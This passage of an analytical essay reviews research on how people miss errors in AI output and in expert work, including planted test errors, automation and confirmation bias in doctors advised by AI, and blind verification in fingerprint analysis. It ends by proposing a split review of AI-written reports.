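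Participants who had expressed doubts about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Their higher accuracy is partly a result of the study's design, since suspicion helps when more than half of a machine's answers are wrong. If the machine were right 99% of the time, the same suspicion would produce mostly false alarms.

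### Planting errors on purpose

If reviewers miss errors because errors are rare, an organisation could add some. Many countries already require this at airports, where a system called Threat Image Projection inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports it, the system immediately shows that the picture was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard have to take more training.

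Laboratory evidence suggests that planting also improves detection. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including making people slow down and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered the planted targets through the task instead. Students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 25 of which contained a T. In one condition, the researchers mixed in 50 more displays that all contained a T, and afterwards showed the students where it was. This raised the share of displays with a T from 10% to 25%. Students found more of the original 25 targets, with no clear increase in false alarms.

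In the next experiment, students looked for both T and O. When all the planted targets were Ts, students got better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested why. Students looked first at shapes resembling the letter the researchers planted most often, but did not inspect more of each display. A final experiment indicated that students improved because they believed targets were more common, not because of the feedback alone.

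The errors planted in AI output therefore have to resemble the real ones. An editor who plants only references by "John Smith and Jane Doe" may teach reviewers to spot obviously fake names. Those reviewers could still miss a reference with real researchers' names and a link to somebody else's paper.

Planting fake references also makes it possible to measure what share of fakes each reviewer misses. Ordinary review can't do this because nobody knows how many errors there were. Suppose a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted references, or 70%, and also finds 7 that the AI invented. If the planted references were exactly as hard to catch as the AI's, those 7 are about 70% of the AI's total, so it invented about 10 and about 3 are still in the text. This estimate is rough because missing 6 of 20 is compatible with a long-run miss rate anywhere from about 12% to 54%. Judging one reviewer fairly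 takes many more than 20 planted references.

An editor can measure how often reviewers miss errors with far fewer planted errors than it would take to reduce the misses. Evans and colleagues inserted enough cases to raise the prevalence of cancer in the clinic from 0.3% to 1%, and the radiologists still missed 30%. Replacing one reference in a list of 40 with an invented one would raise prevalence from PubMed Central's 0.27% to about 2.8%, but most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues reviewed found strong effects of rarity at 2% to 5%. Matching the 25% prevalence in Becker and colleagues' first experiment would mean inventing ten of the 40 references. A reviewer would become suspicious and would spend much of the available time catching errors that the editor had planted.

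Planting errors has other drawbacks. Evans and colleagues had to make up names, birth dates and records for their patients and keep each case out of the official reports. An editor would have to keep a list of the planted references and restore the real ones before publication, because any that were missed would be published as the journal's own fabrications. Reviewers should agree beforehand to occasional tests, as the radiologists did, and some will resent spending unpaid time on them.

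A second reviewer may be a better use of the effort. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images. But double screening is expensive, and Becker and colleagues note conflicting results on whether it reduces the misses that rarity causes.

### Planting errors behind welcome conclusions

None of these experiments varied whether the searcher wanted the result to be true. A radiologist reading a stranger's scan or a student looking for a T has no reason to prefer one answer over another. To measure how agreement affects review, an organisation could repeat Mahoney's experiment with planted references.

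The organisation would first need to know what each reviewer thinks. A survey some time before the review, like the one Beck and colleagues used, would be safer than asking just beforehand, which might give the purpose away. The organisation would then prepare two versions of each report, with opposite conclusions and the same planted reference, and randomly choose which one each reviewer gets. The reference should look equally plausible in both, and the conclusion should be no less likely to be true without it. Otherwise a reviewer could catch the reference by doubting the conclusion, which is a different skill from checking references.

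It would also need a lot of reports. Suppose reviewers miss 70% of the planted references behind welcome conclusions and 50% of those behind unwelcome ones. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the number of planted references needed in each group is about

7.84 × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 90

At one per report, that makes 180 reports. A large journal or AI company could collect that many by pooling its reviewers, but it would learn about the group and very little about any one reviewer.

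If the aim is to improve review and not just measure it, most planted errors should probably go into reports the reviewer agrees with. Reviewers who encounter planted errors only in reports they disagree with may learn to search only those reports, much as the students who saw only planted Ts got no better at finding Os. The comparison is uncertain because T and O have different shapes, while an invented reference looks the same whichever conclusion it supports. Practice on reports they disagree with might therefore help reviewers find errors in reports they agree with, provided they see a reason to look.

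## Professionals advised by AI, when it contradicts them and when it agrees

If Parasuraman and Manzey are right that automation bias affects experts, experienced professionals will sometimes abandon a correct judgement because a machine contradicts it. Medicine is a good field for testing this, because researchers can choose scans whose diagnosis they already know and decide when the AI's suggestion will be wrong. They can also study cases where the AI makes a mistake the doctor had already made.

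### Wrong advice against a correct judgement

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category from BI-RADS, the standard system for describing breast images. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the AI, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

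| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still read only 45.5% of these mammograms correctly. That figure is rough because the most experienced group had only five radiologists. They had over 15 years' experience on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

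The radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The gap between 82.3% and 45.5% therefore combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. Some radiologists must have given up a correct judgement, while others would have chosen the same wrong category anyway and only had it confirmed by the suggestion. The gap doesn't separate these two failures.

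In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery, in 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI marked harmless features as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers called 63.3% of these scans unremarkable when reading alone, but only 23.3% when they saw the AI's marks. For moderately experienced readers the figure fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. These figures are rough, because each group gave only 30 ratings in each condition, but they are consistent with the idea that experience gives people knowledge to check a machine's answer against.

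Research on skin disease supports the same conclusion. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that people without medical training deferred to a language model's diagnoses even when these were wrong, while clinicians caught its errors.

Experience may help only when it is relevant to the case. Digital Health Insights describes experiments in which an AI system sorted fictitious patients by how well they would respond to a treatment. The labels were wrong, and the doctors could see from the results that patients in both groups did equally well. They still believed the labels, much as lay people had in an earlier experiment. Because the treatment was invented, even a doctor who had treated thousands of real patients had no experience of it to check the labels against.

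Knowing about AI's weaknesses might also help experts catch its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians from several institutions in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Three other physicians, who did not know which group each participant was in, scored the answers for the diagnoses, the evidence offered and the proposed next steps. Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those whose recommendations included errors averaged 73.3%.

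Only half the cases had flawed recommendations, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice the 11.6-point gap. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so physicians who relied on the recommendations may have lost even more.

Physicians in the trial were still susceptible to bad advice after 20 hours of training. Every physician had taken the training and could consult the model, so the trial can't show whether the training helped or whether flawed advice left them worse off than no advice.

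In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews this trial and the mammogram experiment and considers the evidence of harm too limited to show how large or lasting the effects are. The evidence of benefit is stronger for some tasks. In a Swedish screening trial with 105,934 participants, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. An experiment in which a third or half of the AI's suggestions are wrong shows how people handle its mistakes, but is little help in deciding whether they should use the AI.

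### When the AI marks nothing

A computer aid can also mislead a specialist by failing to point something out. Older aids for mammography marked suspicious areas on the image. In a British study, 50 professionals read 180 mammograms, 60 of which showed cancer, once with such an aid and once without. In the original analysis, the aid made no significant difference on average.

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, looked at the same data again to see whether the aid had helped some readers and hindered others. They measured each reader's skill without the aid as

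skill = share of cancers recalled − share of healthy cases recalled

where "recalled" means that the reader would have called the woman back for more tests. They counted a cancer as difficult if at least half of the readers missed it without the aid.

With the aid, the 44 less skilled readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easy cancers, but the six most skilled found 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 difficult ones. The most skilled readers had caught about 40% of the difficult cancers without the aid, so with it they missed roughly a third of those they would otherwise have found.

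The aid had correctly marked only 4 of the 15 difficult cancers, so in most cases readers had no mark to accept or reject. They may have suspected a cancer and dismissed it when they saw no mark, or they may have looked less carefully and never suspected one. A later eye-tracking study, reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, supports the second explanation. When an AI wrongly cleared a mammogram, median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and readers spent less time looking at the cancers.

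The result for the six skilled readers is tentative. Povyakalo and colleagues set the cutoffs between skilled and unskilled readers, and between easy and difficult cancers, after seeing where the aid seemed to help and hurt. They also chose the six for their performance without the aid, so some may have done well by chance. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt this, because across all 50 readers they found no significant correlation between skill, as they measured it, and the share of cancers found.

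A reviewer who uses software to flag doubtful references could make the same mistake. If the software flags three of 40, the reviewer may check the other 37 less carefully than they would have without it.

### Advice that matches what people already think

In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested whether professionals follow a machine's advice because it comes from a machine or because they agree with it. They gave 124 Dutch police officers descriptions of crimes and had a mock AI system advise them on how to close off the area. They varied whether the advice fitted the officers' professional intuition and whether it came with an explanation. In 294 decisions, officers trusted and followed advice that matched their own view, and the explanations had no effect on trust. The researchers concluded that officers show confirmation bias rather than automation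 bias.

Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, gave mental health professionals and psychology students recommendations from a mock AI system on how to assess patients and what care they needed. Participants were more willing to trust and accept a recommendation that agreed with their initial diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that contradicted their diagnosis.

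People naturally act on advice they agree with. Even an officer who ignored the AI would appear to follow it whenever it matched his own plan. The trust ratings are more informative, but a person who is usually right has good reason to trust a source that agrees with him. Scepticism towards advice they disagree with protects specialists from the AI's mistakes, but can also lead them to reject correct advice. To find out whether people miss mistakes in advice they agree with, researchers need tasks with a known answer and a record of what each person thought before seeing the AI's answer.

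In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) studied false confirmation, in which a person makes a mistake and an AI's wrong answer supports it. Nearly all of their 28 participants were pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. Participants first looked at 20 images of tissue and estimated, without help, what percentage of the cells in each were tumour cells. Pathologists make such estimates routinely and often disagree on them. At least two weeks later, participants saw the same images again with estimates from a real AI model, which was very accurate on about half of the images and made realistic mistakes on the rest.

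Suppose that the true figure is 45%. A pathologist working alone says 70%, the AI says 60%, and the pathologist's final answer is 63%. All three estimates are too high, so this counts as false confirmation. To measure how far the pathologist moved towards the AI, the researchers used

weight on the AI = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

which here is 7 / (3 + 7) = 0.7. A weight of 0 means that the pathologist ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means that the pathologist adopted its figure.

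The researchers first examined cases in which the first, final and AI estimates were all too high or all too low. For every ten points between a pathologist's first estimate and the AI's, the final estimate was about six points from the AI's. This alone is not evidence of bias, because a pathologist who always moved 39% of the way towards the AI, whether or not they agreed with it, would produce the same result.

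Rosbach and colleagues recognised this problem and ran a second analysis to estimate how strongly each final answer depended on the pathologist's first estimate and on the AI's. They compared cases where the two estimates were within 15 points of each other with cases where they were further apart.

| | First and AI estimates close | First and AI estimates far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 78 | 139 |
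| Influence of the first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Influence of the AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Average weight on the AI | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

Pathologists seem to have relied on the AI more when it was close to their own mistaken estimate, and they were more confident in the result. But the evidence is weaker than the middle rows suggest. When two estimates are close together, it is hard to determine statistically which one the final answer followed, and the difference in the simpler measure of weight is small (0.55 against 0.49). The pathologists might also have been more confident simply because the images on which they and the AI agreed looked clearer.

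The analysis also left out every case in which the final estimate came within five points of the truth, which excluded cases where a pathologist first shared the AI's mistake and then corrected it. The experiment therefore gives some idea of how pathologists use advice that agrees with them, but not of how often they catch a shared mistake.

On half of the images, participants also faced a ten-second countdown. The image blurred after three quarters of that time, though they could still enter an estimate. Under time pressure, the average weight on the AI rose from 0.49 to 0.55, although the researchers had expected hurried pathologists to fall back on their own beliefs. The link between the first estimate and the distance from the AI's figure also weakened, from 0.65 to 0.56. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that time pressure reduced confirmation bias because automation bias became dominant.

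The first half of that explanation may be unnecessary, because the link would weaken by exactly this much if hurried pathologists moved 44% of the way towards the AI instead of 35%, whether or not it agreed with them. The experiment does show fairly clearly that people rely on the AI more when they are short of time, and most of the reviewers whom Fang and colleagues surveyed said they were short of time.

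### Both failures in the same doctors

Most of these experiments examine only one of the two failures or can't separate them. *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration* (Rosenbacke, 2025) compares them directly. Eleven physicians diagnosed recurrent ear infections in children, first alone, then with an AI's advice, and finally with an explanation of that advice. They talked through their reasoning at each step. Across 330 diagnoses, more than two thirds of all errors were cases in which the physician and the AI were both wrong. In these cases, the physicians appeared to trust the AI blindly.

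A larger dataset comes from 109 clinicians who judged whether skin lesions were melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or harmless moles. They diagnosed the lesions alone and then, at least two weeks later, diagnosed the same lesions with an AI that explained its answers. In *Reply to*, their response to a comment by Rosenbacke and two colleagues, Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) counted how often the clinicians changed their diagnosis. The figures below cover only the cases in which the AI was wrong.

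| Clinicians | AI contradicted a correct diagnosis | Clinician gave it up | AI shared a mistake | Clinician kept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 109 | 146 | 64 (44%) | 150 | 131 (87%) |
| 15 most accurate | 26 | 12 (46%) | 13 | 12 (92%) |
| 20 least accurate | 24 | 6 (25%) | 41 | 37 (90%) |

Clinicians ended up with the right diagnosis 56% of the time when a wrong AI contradicted them, but only 13% of the time when it made the same mistake they had. Part of that gap reflects whether their initial diagnosis was right, because someone who never changed a diagnosis would be right in all of the first cases and none of the second. A fairer comparison is how often they changed their diagnoses. Counting right and wrong advice together, they changed 52% of the diagnoses that the AI contradicted and 8% of those it agreed with.

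Some of that 8% probably had nothing to do with the AI, since people don't always judge the same image the same way two weeks later. Clinicians changed their diagnosis somewhat more often when both they and the AI were wrong (13%) than when both were right (7%). A few may have still had doubts after the AI agreed with them. But people also judge difficult lesions less consistently, which would produce the same difference.

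The AI did not cause the 131 shared mistakes that clinicians kept. They had already made those mistakes by themselves and might have repeated most of them without it. The 64 correct diagnoses they gave up are better evidence of harm, though a few of those changes may also have been due to chance. Overall the AI helped, and wrong diagnoses fell from 509 to 413 out of 1,508. But when an AI agrees with a clinician, the clinician may believe the diagnosis has been checked and be less likely to ask a colleague.

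The figures for the most and least accurate clinicians don't support the idea that expertise helps people resist wrong advice. The best clinicians gave up correct diagnoses at least as often as the worst, and their total errors rose from 26 to 38. The numbers are small, and the difference between the two rates, 46% and 25%, could easily be chance. With only about 14 diagnoses per clinician, some of the best were probably lucky the first time, and their scores would have fallen anyway. Still, they were right about 87% of the time and the AI about 80%, so they had more reason than the other clinicians to trust themselves, and nothing here suggests that their skill protected them.

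Skill made even less difference when the AI agreed. When the AI made the same mistake they had, both groups kept their wrong answer about nine times in ten. *Why Better Information Does Not Ensure Better Decisions* (2026), a bachelor's thesis by Victor Rosenbacke, divided dermatologists into four groups by skill and found that none of the groups reliably caught such mistakes. The thesis probably draws on the same 109 clinicians, so it isn't independent confirmation.

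In these experiments, experience helped the radiologists reading mammograms and brain scans resist wrong advice, but it didn't clearly help with melanoma. No experiment found that experience helped people notice a mistake once the AI had agreed with it. This makes sense if specialists use their knowledge mainly when something conflicts with it. A radiologist who sees a healthy artery that the AI has marked as an aneurysm has to decide which reading to believe. But if the radiologist has already mistaken a harmless feature for an aneurysm, the AI's mark gives them no reason to reconsider.

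### Why experts and machines make the same mistakes

Agreement would be strong evidence if doctors and AI systems made their mistakes independently of each other. Wies and colleagues describe the clinicians' and the AI's correctness as independent, because the clinicians gave their first diagnosis without seeing the AI's. That means that the AI had not influenced them, but both could still find the same lesions difficult. Their own figures show that this happened. The clinicians were wrong in 509 of the 1,508 cases and the AI in 296. If the mistakes were unrelated, the number of cases in which both were wrong would be about

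1,508 × (509/1,508) × (296/1,508) ≈ 100

The actual number was 150, so when a clinician and the AI agreed, they were wrong 15% of the time, compared with the 11% expected if their mistakes were unrelated.

The AI shared the largest proportion of mistakes with the best clinicians. It made 13 of the same 26 mistakes as they did (50%), compared with 41 of the 145 made by the worst clinicians (28%). Lesions that a very good dermatologist gets wrong are probably unusual in ways that also make them difficult for an AI. Povyakalo and colleagues likewise found that cancers the average reader missed were also difficult for the most skilled readers and for the computer aid. So although experts make fewer mistakes, a machine may be less likely to contradict the ones they do make.

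Doctors don't seem to allow for the overlap between an AI's evidence and their own. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists AI predictions and found that their performance did not improve on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had already seen. A radiologist who assumes this independence will count agreement with the AI as new evidence, even though much of that agreement comes from their looking at the same image.

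Rejecting correct AI advice also leads to errors. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians scored 76% on difficult cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. In the melanoma study, clinicians kept a wrong diagnosis in 160 of the 359 cases in which the AI correctly contradicted them. A specialist whose only lesson from these experiments is to distrust AI would keep more of their own mistakes.

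Language models learn from the literature specialists write and read, so they could easily repeat a field's mistaken assumptions. If most researchers wrongly believe that a treatment works, a model trained on their papers may well write that it does. A specialist reviewing the model's report would then agree with it because both relied on the same papers, and the agreement would add little evidence that the treatment works.

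Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, think that mistakes shared by a physician and an AI are very hard to detect, and advise physicians to decide before they consult an AI. There is some evidence that this reduces deference. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians were noticeably more likely to defer to an AI's diagnosis if they saw it before forming their own. But the physicians in Rosenbacke's ear infection study had all decided first, and shared mistakes still made up most of their errors. Deciding first keeps the AI from influencing the first diagnosis, but it doesn't give a doctor who has decided wrongly any reason to reconsider.

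### Whether explanations prompt a second look

An explanation could supply that reason. A doctor who agrees with an AI's diagnosis may notice that its explanation relies on something that isn't in the scan.

The evidence that this happens is thin. Explanations made no difference to the police officers' trust. In the melanoma study, clinicians overrode a correct AI in 170 of 359 cases when it gave only an answer, and in 160 when it also gave an explanation. The physicians in Rosenbacke's study trusted the AI more when it gave explanations, and in his review of earlier research he warns that explanations can lead doctors to rely on AI too much.

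Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases. Some worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a single diagnosis, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. Those who saw a single diagnosis or a list did not do significantly better than those who worked alone.

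Spitzer and colleagues think that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors, but some of their results are evidence against this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists who saw the full reasoning followed the model 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.6% for those who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. Those who saw a list followed its first suggestion 80.0% of the time. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 75% for the single diagnosis), so some of the benefit came from better advice. When they compared only cases in which the model's output was equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant.

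The experiment is also relevant to fabricated support because the explanations contained errors, sometimes even when the diagnosis was right. Radiologists adopted the diagnosis about as often when the explanation was wrong as when it was correct. This may be reasonable, since a radiologist who can see that the diagnosis is right should accept it even if the explanation is bad. But we can't tell from the choice of diagnosis whether the radiologist noticed the bad explanation, which a reviewer deciding whether to publish it would need to do.

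Agreement may also change how sure people feel without changing what they do. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes radiology residents who reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. They sometimes changed a category because the AI had pointed out something they had missed. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. The researchers suggest that this may be "passive reassurance", in which confidence changes without the doctor looking at the image again.

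### Whether experts notice that they have been influenced

Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, argues that specialists mostly can't tell when an AI is influencing them, which makes the influence hard to guard against. He describes a neuroscientist who asks AI for comments on her grant proposals and isn't worried about its influence, because she thinks actively and doesn't feel bound by its suggestions. Requarth accepts that she can recognise a scientifically wrong suggestion, but doubts that she can notice a change in which problems seem important to her. If an AI points out a weakness in a draft, the writer may reject the proposed solution and still spend the afternoon on that weakness instead of a more serious one.

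In one experiment, researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated asking prices, which swayed both groups' valuations equally. The students admitted this, but the agents, who had seven to nine years' experience on average, largely denied it and said they had relied on the property and the neighbourhood. Their experience had given them a more plausible explanation of their valuations, but it left out the influence of the asking price.

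The rest of his evidence is less direct. He cites the six skilled mammogram readers, but Povyakalo and colleagues did not study whether those readers noticed the aid's effect. He also describes a 1997 experiment in which praise from a computer made people feel better about their performance even when they knew it had nothing to do with how well they had done. In a 2026 experiment, biased suggestions from an AI writing tool shifted people's opinions on issues such as the death penalty. Most of those people didn't notice the shift, and warnings made no difference, but they were not specialists writing about their own subject. In another study, people answered law school admission questions with ChatGPT's help. Those who knew more about AI were more confident in their answers but worse at judging how well they had done. However, knowing about AI is different from knowing the law.

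Requarth admits that nobody has run the study that would settle the matter by following scientists as they use AI in their own fields and checking for changes in their thinking that they haven't noticed. He allows that scientists may be harder to influence than most people, but thinks anyone who claims to be an exception should have to prove it.

Such a study would need a record of what the scientists thought before they used the AI, since their memories would be unreliable for the same reason as the estate agents' explanations. It would also need a comparison group working without AI, because scientists change their minds for many other reasons. Even then, it would detect only changes of opinion, so it would miss a scientist whose mistaken view the AI had confirmed, who would hold the same view before and after, perhaps with more confidence.

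## Fingerprint examiners and review that withholds the expected answer

Police archives keep the verdicts of fingerprint examiners, who compare a latent print, left by accident at a crime scene, with a clear print from a suspect. Years later, a researcher can give the same examiner the same two prints with a different account of the case and see whether the verdict changes.

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested five fingerprint examiners who had an average of 17 years' experience. All five had agreed to be tested at some point in the following year, but didn't know when. For each of them, the researchers found a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match in a real investigation in 2000. Two other experts, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched. A colleague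 then asked each examiner to look at their pair, saying it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, when it linked a print from the investigation to Brandon Mayfield, an innocent lawyer in Oregon. The examiners could take as much time as they wanted and were told to ignore the story.

Only one of them called the prints a match again. Three now said the prints came from different people, and one said there was too little information to decide.

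The experiment had no comparison group of examiners who looked at their old cases again without a story, and some people would have changed their minds anyway. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, cite a study in which examiners who saw the same prints twice reached a different conclusion 10% of the time. At that rate, the chance that at least four out of five would change their verdict is

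5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0005

or about one in 2,000. Even if these prints were difficult enough to produce a change 30% of the time, the chance would be only 3%. The story therefore almost certainly made a difference. But four out of five is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%, so we can't tell how many examiners such a story would sway.

The story was also unusually strong, because it gave the examiners the answer and came from a famous case. Weaker hints seem to have less effect. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports a follow-up in which examiners heard that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. They changed 17% of their earlier judgements, which isn't far above the 10% that examiners change without any hint.

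The five examiners heard the story before they looked at the prints, so it gave them an expectation rather than contradicting a judgment they had just made. A reviewer who reads an AI report's summary before its references is in a similar position.

Later, much larger studies found that examiners very rarely match prints from different people. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs. They declared a match in six of 4,083 comparisons between different people's prints, or 0.1%. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) tested 156 examiners on pairs found by searching the FBI's database and found a rate of 0.2%, with one examiner making most of the errors.

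These results conflict less with the 2006 experiment than they seem to. The three examiners who reversed their verdicts had wrongly ruled out a true match, which is a much more common mistake than declaring a false one. In the 2011 study, examiners made it 7.5% of the time, and 85% of them made it at least once. The large studies also gave examiners no misleading story. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* (Quigley-McBride and Blackall, 2025) points out that examiners in such studies know that researchers are testing them, which may make them more cautious about declaring a match. It also cites false-match rates of 15.9% and 18.1% in other research, though it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from differences in procedure. Together, the findings suggest that examiners can be very accurate when nobody tells them what to expect, which is a good reason to withhold the expected answer.

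### Checking a colleague's verdict

The FBI examiners who verified the Mayfield match already knew the first examiner's verdict. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite research showing that verifiers who know a colleague's verdict tend to agree with it. In a Rhode Island case described by Scientific American, examiners wrongly decided that the same gun had fired two cartridge cases. They concentrated on the few markings that lined up and overlooked that one cartridge case showed rounded corners and the other square ones. Colleagues who knew the verdict then verified it, which made the problem worse.

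A blind verifier examines the evidence without knowing what the first examiner decided. *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison*, a field study of real firearms cases, found that the odds of two examiners disagreeing about the strength of the evidence were about five times higher when the second was blind. For example, if verifiers who knew the first verdict disagreed with it in 5% of cases, blind ones would disagree in about 21%. But nobody knows the true answer in real cases, so the extra disagreement doesn't prove that blind verifiers are more accurate.

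The 2011 fingerprint study used prints with known answers. Examiners made six false matches, but no two made the same one, so a blind second examiner would have exposed them all. Wrongly ruling out a true match was harder to catch. Examiners did this 7.5% of the time, so if their mistakes were independent, two examiners would both make one on the same print about 0.56% of the time (0.075²). The study's estimate was higher, at 0.85%, because some prints mislead more people than others. A blind second examiner would still disagree with nearly nine in ten of these mistakes, and the laboratory could then look into them.

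A laboratory can easily reveal the first examiner's verdict by accident. If it sends only matches for verification, every verifier knows that the first examiner declared a match. The 2011 study therefore recommends mixing in cases with other verdicts.

### Linear sequential unmasking

A fingerprint examiner can't stay blind to everything, because comparing two prints means looking at both. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, propose a procedure called linear sequential unmasking, which controls when the examiner sees each piece of information. For a fingerprint, it works like this:

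1. The examiner studies the crime-scene print alone and records its features.
2. The examiner records how confident they are in this analysis.
3. The examiner sees the suspect's print and compares the two.
4. If the comparison makes the examiner want to revise the first analysis, they log the change and keep to limits that the laboratory has set in advance.

The examiner gets other information they need as late as possible. A case manager can hold back information the examiner doesn't need, such as a confession.

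The order matters because latent prints are often smudged or incomplete. An examiner who has just studied a suspect's print may see its features in an otherwise meaningless smudge, and then count those features as evidence of a match. The official review of the Mayfield case concluded that comparing the prints side by side had probably encouraged this circular reasoning.

An earlier version of the procedure let examiners make any number of changes as long as they documented them. Dror and colleagues object that documentation makes biased changes visible but doesn't prevent them. They suggest capping the number of changes, or letting examiners add features but not delete any. Examiners could also be allowed to revise a judgement fairly easily if they had recorded it as tentative, while changing a confident one might require a blind review by someone else. The researchers don't propose banning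 all changes, because seeing the suspect's print can also help an examiner notice a real oversight.

Many experts don't compare samples. A pathologist investigating a death has no suspect's print to put aside, but may hear a detective's theory before seeing the body. In 2021, Dror and Kukucka extended the procedure to such decisions by having the laboratory or the expert rate each piece of information for biasing power (how strongly it pushes towards one conclusion), objectivity and relevance to the task. The expert starts with whatever is most relevant and objective and least biasing, which for the pathologist is the body, as *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains. Quigley-McBride and colleagues made a worksheet for scoring these ratings from 1 to 5. For biasing power, they give a crime-scene sample 1, another examiner's verdict 4 and a suspect's confession 5. In *Biased and Biasing*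 (2025), Dror applies the same idea to juries, who he thinks should hear a recording before reading the transcript.

There is much more evidence for the problem than for this solution. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found 29 studies showing confirmation bias across 14 forensic disciplines. The research on blind verification supports keeping the expected answer from an examiner, but it doesn't test the fixed order, the confidence ratings or the limits on changes. Quigley-McBride and colleagues wrote in 2022 that discussion of the procedure had been conceptual and that laboratories had to work out how to use it themselves. A better test would randomly assign cases with known answers to the ordinary procedure or the new one and count the errors under each.

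### Splitting the review of an AI report

An AI report often states its conclusion in the title or the first paragraph, so the reviewer learns the expected answer before seeing any evidence. An editor could avoid this by dividing the review between two people.

Suppose an AI report concludes that school uniforms improve attendance and cites 40 studies. The first person, the source checker, gets the references and any data, but not the report's title, summary or conclusion. The checker looks up each reference, checks that the authors, title and identifier belong to the same work, and writes down what the study found. The checker sees the sentence that cites the study only after this, and then decides whether it matches what the study found. Any later change to the notes goes in a log.

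The second person, a specialist, judges the argument. The specialist reads the checker's notes on what the studies found and writes down what conclusion those findings support before seeing the AI's conclusion. The specialist then reads the whole report, because a fault may lie in how the parts fit together, as when a correct table doesn't answer the question in the title.

The checker may still guess the report's conclusion after reading ten sentences that say uniforms raised attendance. To make guessing harder, the editor can mix in references from other reports, including some with the opposite conclusion, much as a laboratory mixes cases with different verdicts. It also helps that the checker has already written down each study's finding before reading the sentence that cites it.

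A checker who doesn't know the conclusion also can't tell which references it depends on. This matters if the checker can't look up everything, and 40 references at five minutes each would take more than three hours. The editor could mark the important references without saying what conclusion they support. Withholding the conclusion doesn't make a few random look-ups more likely to find an invented reference, but it removes one reason for the checker to stop early.

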